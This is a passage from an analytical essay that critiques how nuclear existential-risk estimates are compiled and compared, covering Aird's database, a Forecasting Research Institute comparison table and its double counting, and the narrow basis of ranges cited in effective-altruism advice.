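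Extrapolation brings a different problem, because it often combines estimates from different people, which may not describe the same event. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* puts the chance of a nuclear war at 1.1% a year. At a constant rate, that is about 58% between 2021 and 2100. Multiplying that 58% by Ord's 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential gives an existential risk of about 1.2%, roughly twelve times Ord's own figure. But Ord's 2% is for full-scale wars, and most of the wars in the 1.1% would presumably be smaller.

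The 1.1% is also an average. Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, giving each estimate equal weight. Metaforecast lists the result as a single forecast, with a note that it may not be the writer's own estimate. A compiler who included it alongside the estimates it combines would count those estimates twice.

Aird also wondered whether he should multiply distributions instead of single numbers, which can give a very different result. If someone thinks the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the middle value is 0.1%, but the highest value pulls the average up to 0.37%. Multiplying by a 5% chance of war gives 0.005% with the middle value and about 0.019% with the average. The larger figure is the right one for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but a database of single best guesses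 may not contain enough information to calculate it.

In the slides, Aird lists ways the project could do harm. Some repeat his worries about the first database, such as anchoring and estimates that are not independent. He also worried that anything built from noisy or biased estimates would be noisy or biased too, and that a database might give too much prominence to one kind of evidence or spread information that is dangerous in itself.

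He expected some of the damage to be to reputations, and imagined being accused of opposite faults. One critic might say that he was "dangerously implying nuclear war is unlikely", and another that he was taking seriously the alarmist guesses of bloggers and cranks. He added that the project might not be worth the time, since people often disagree about something other than the level of risk. In that case it might be more useful to collect estimates of how a disaster would unfold, or of how well different measures would work.

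I think the last doubt is the strongest.

The estimates in the eight nuclear rows differ by a factor of about 5,000, which is too much for their median to guide policy. But a funder who knew that much of the gap comes from beliefs about nuclear winter would at least know which research to pay for.

### Six nuclear estimates in one table

Aird's database produced a headline figure, which the Forecasting Research Institute placed in a comparison table in August 2023:

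| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aird, 2021 | Nuclear risk's contribution to total existential risk by 2100 (extrapolated median) | 1.58% |
| 2008 Oxford survey | Human extinction from all nuclear wars before 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament's nuclear experts, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe through nuclear war by 2120 | 0.1% |
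| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" by 2115 | 0.005% |

The institute's warning that each forecast was of "a slightly different outcome" understates the differences. Aird's row could include the ways a nuclear war makes other dangers worse, and the tournament's rows leave out a collapse that ends humanity's prospects but leaves more than 5,000 people alive.

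The top row also differs in kind because it is a median of other people's estimates, which the institute doesn't list. The two tournament figures date from 2022, too late to be included. The other three very probably were included, because Aird wanted to collect every relevant estimate and Aird's first database already had all three in its nuclear section. If so, the table presents the median as though it were a fourth opinion, alongside three of the estimates used to calculate it.

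At least three other inputs would then have to be at or above 1.58%, because all three of these are below the median. Aird's database probably contained higher estimates that the institute had no reason to show, but a reader who saw only the table would conclude that he was more worried about nuclear war than anyone else on the list.

The tournament's rows are not independent of the older ones either. Forecasters who answered its question on nuclear catastrophe received a list of earlier forecasts, which included Ord's, Pamlin and Armstrong's and the 2008 survey's. The list also attributed four figures to Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours:

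| Event | 2008 survey, by 2100 | Attributed to Todd, by 2117 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills a billion people | 10% | 10% |
| Nuclear war ends humanity or civilisation | 1% | 1% |
| Nuclear terrorism kills a billion people | 1% | 1% |
| Nuclear terrorism ends humanity or civilisation | 0.03% | 0.03% |

All four match, so Todd's article almost certainly repeated the survey. The forecasters therefore saw the results of one conference questionnaire twice, under two names and two deadlines, and could reasonably have thought that a second person had reached the same view.

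The institute concluded that its forecasters' predictions were within the range of earlier ones. This is true even without Aird's figure, but it is a weak result. The range from 0.005% to 1.58% spans a factor of more than 300, so only a very unusual forecast would fall outside it.

The same range also appears in advice on what to work on. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the *nuclear weapons problem profile* gives 0.005% and 1% as the lowest and highest estimates of the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century. The range depends entirely on these two estimates. The lower matches Pamlin and Armstrong's figure, from a report whose method Beard and colleagues criticised as not transparent, and the higher matches the 2008 survey's, which is the median answer of at most 13 people at a conference.
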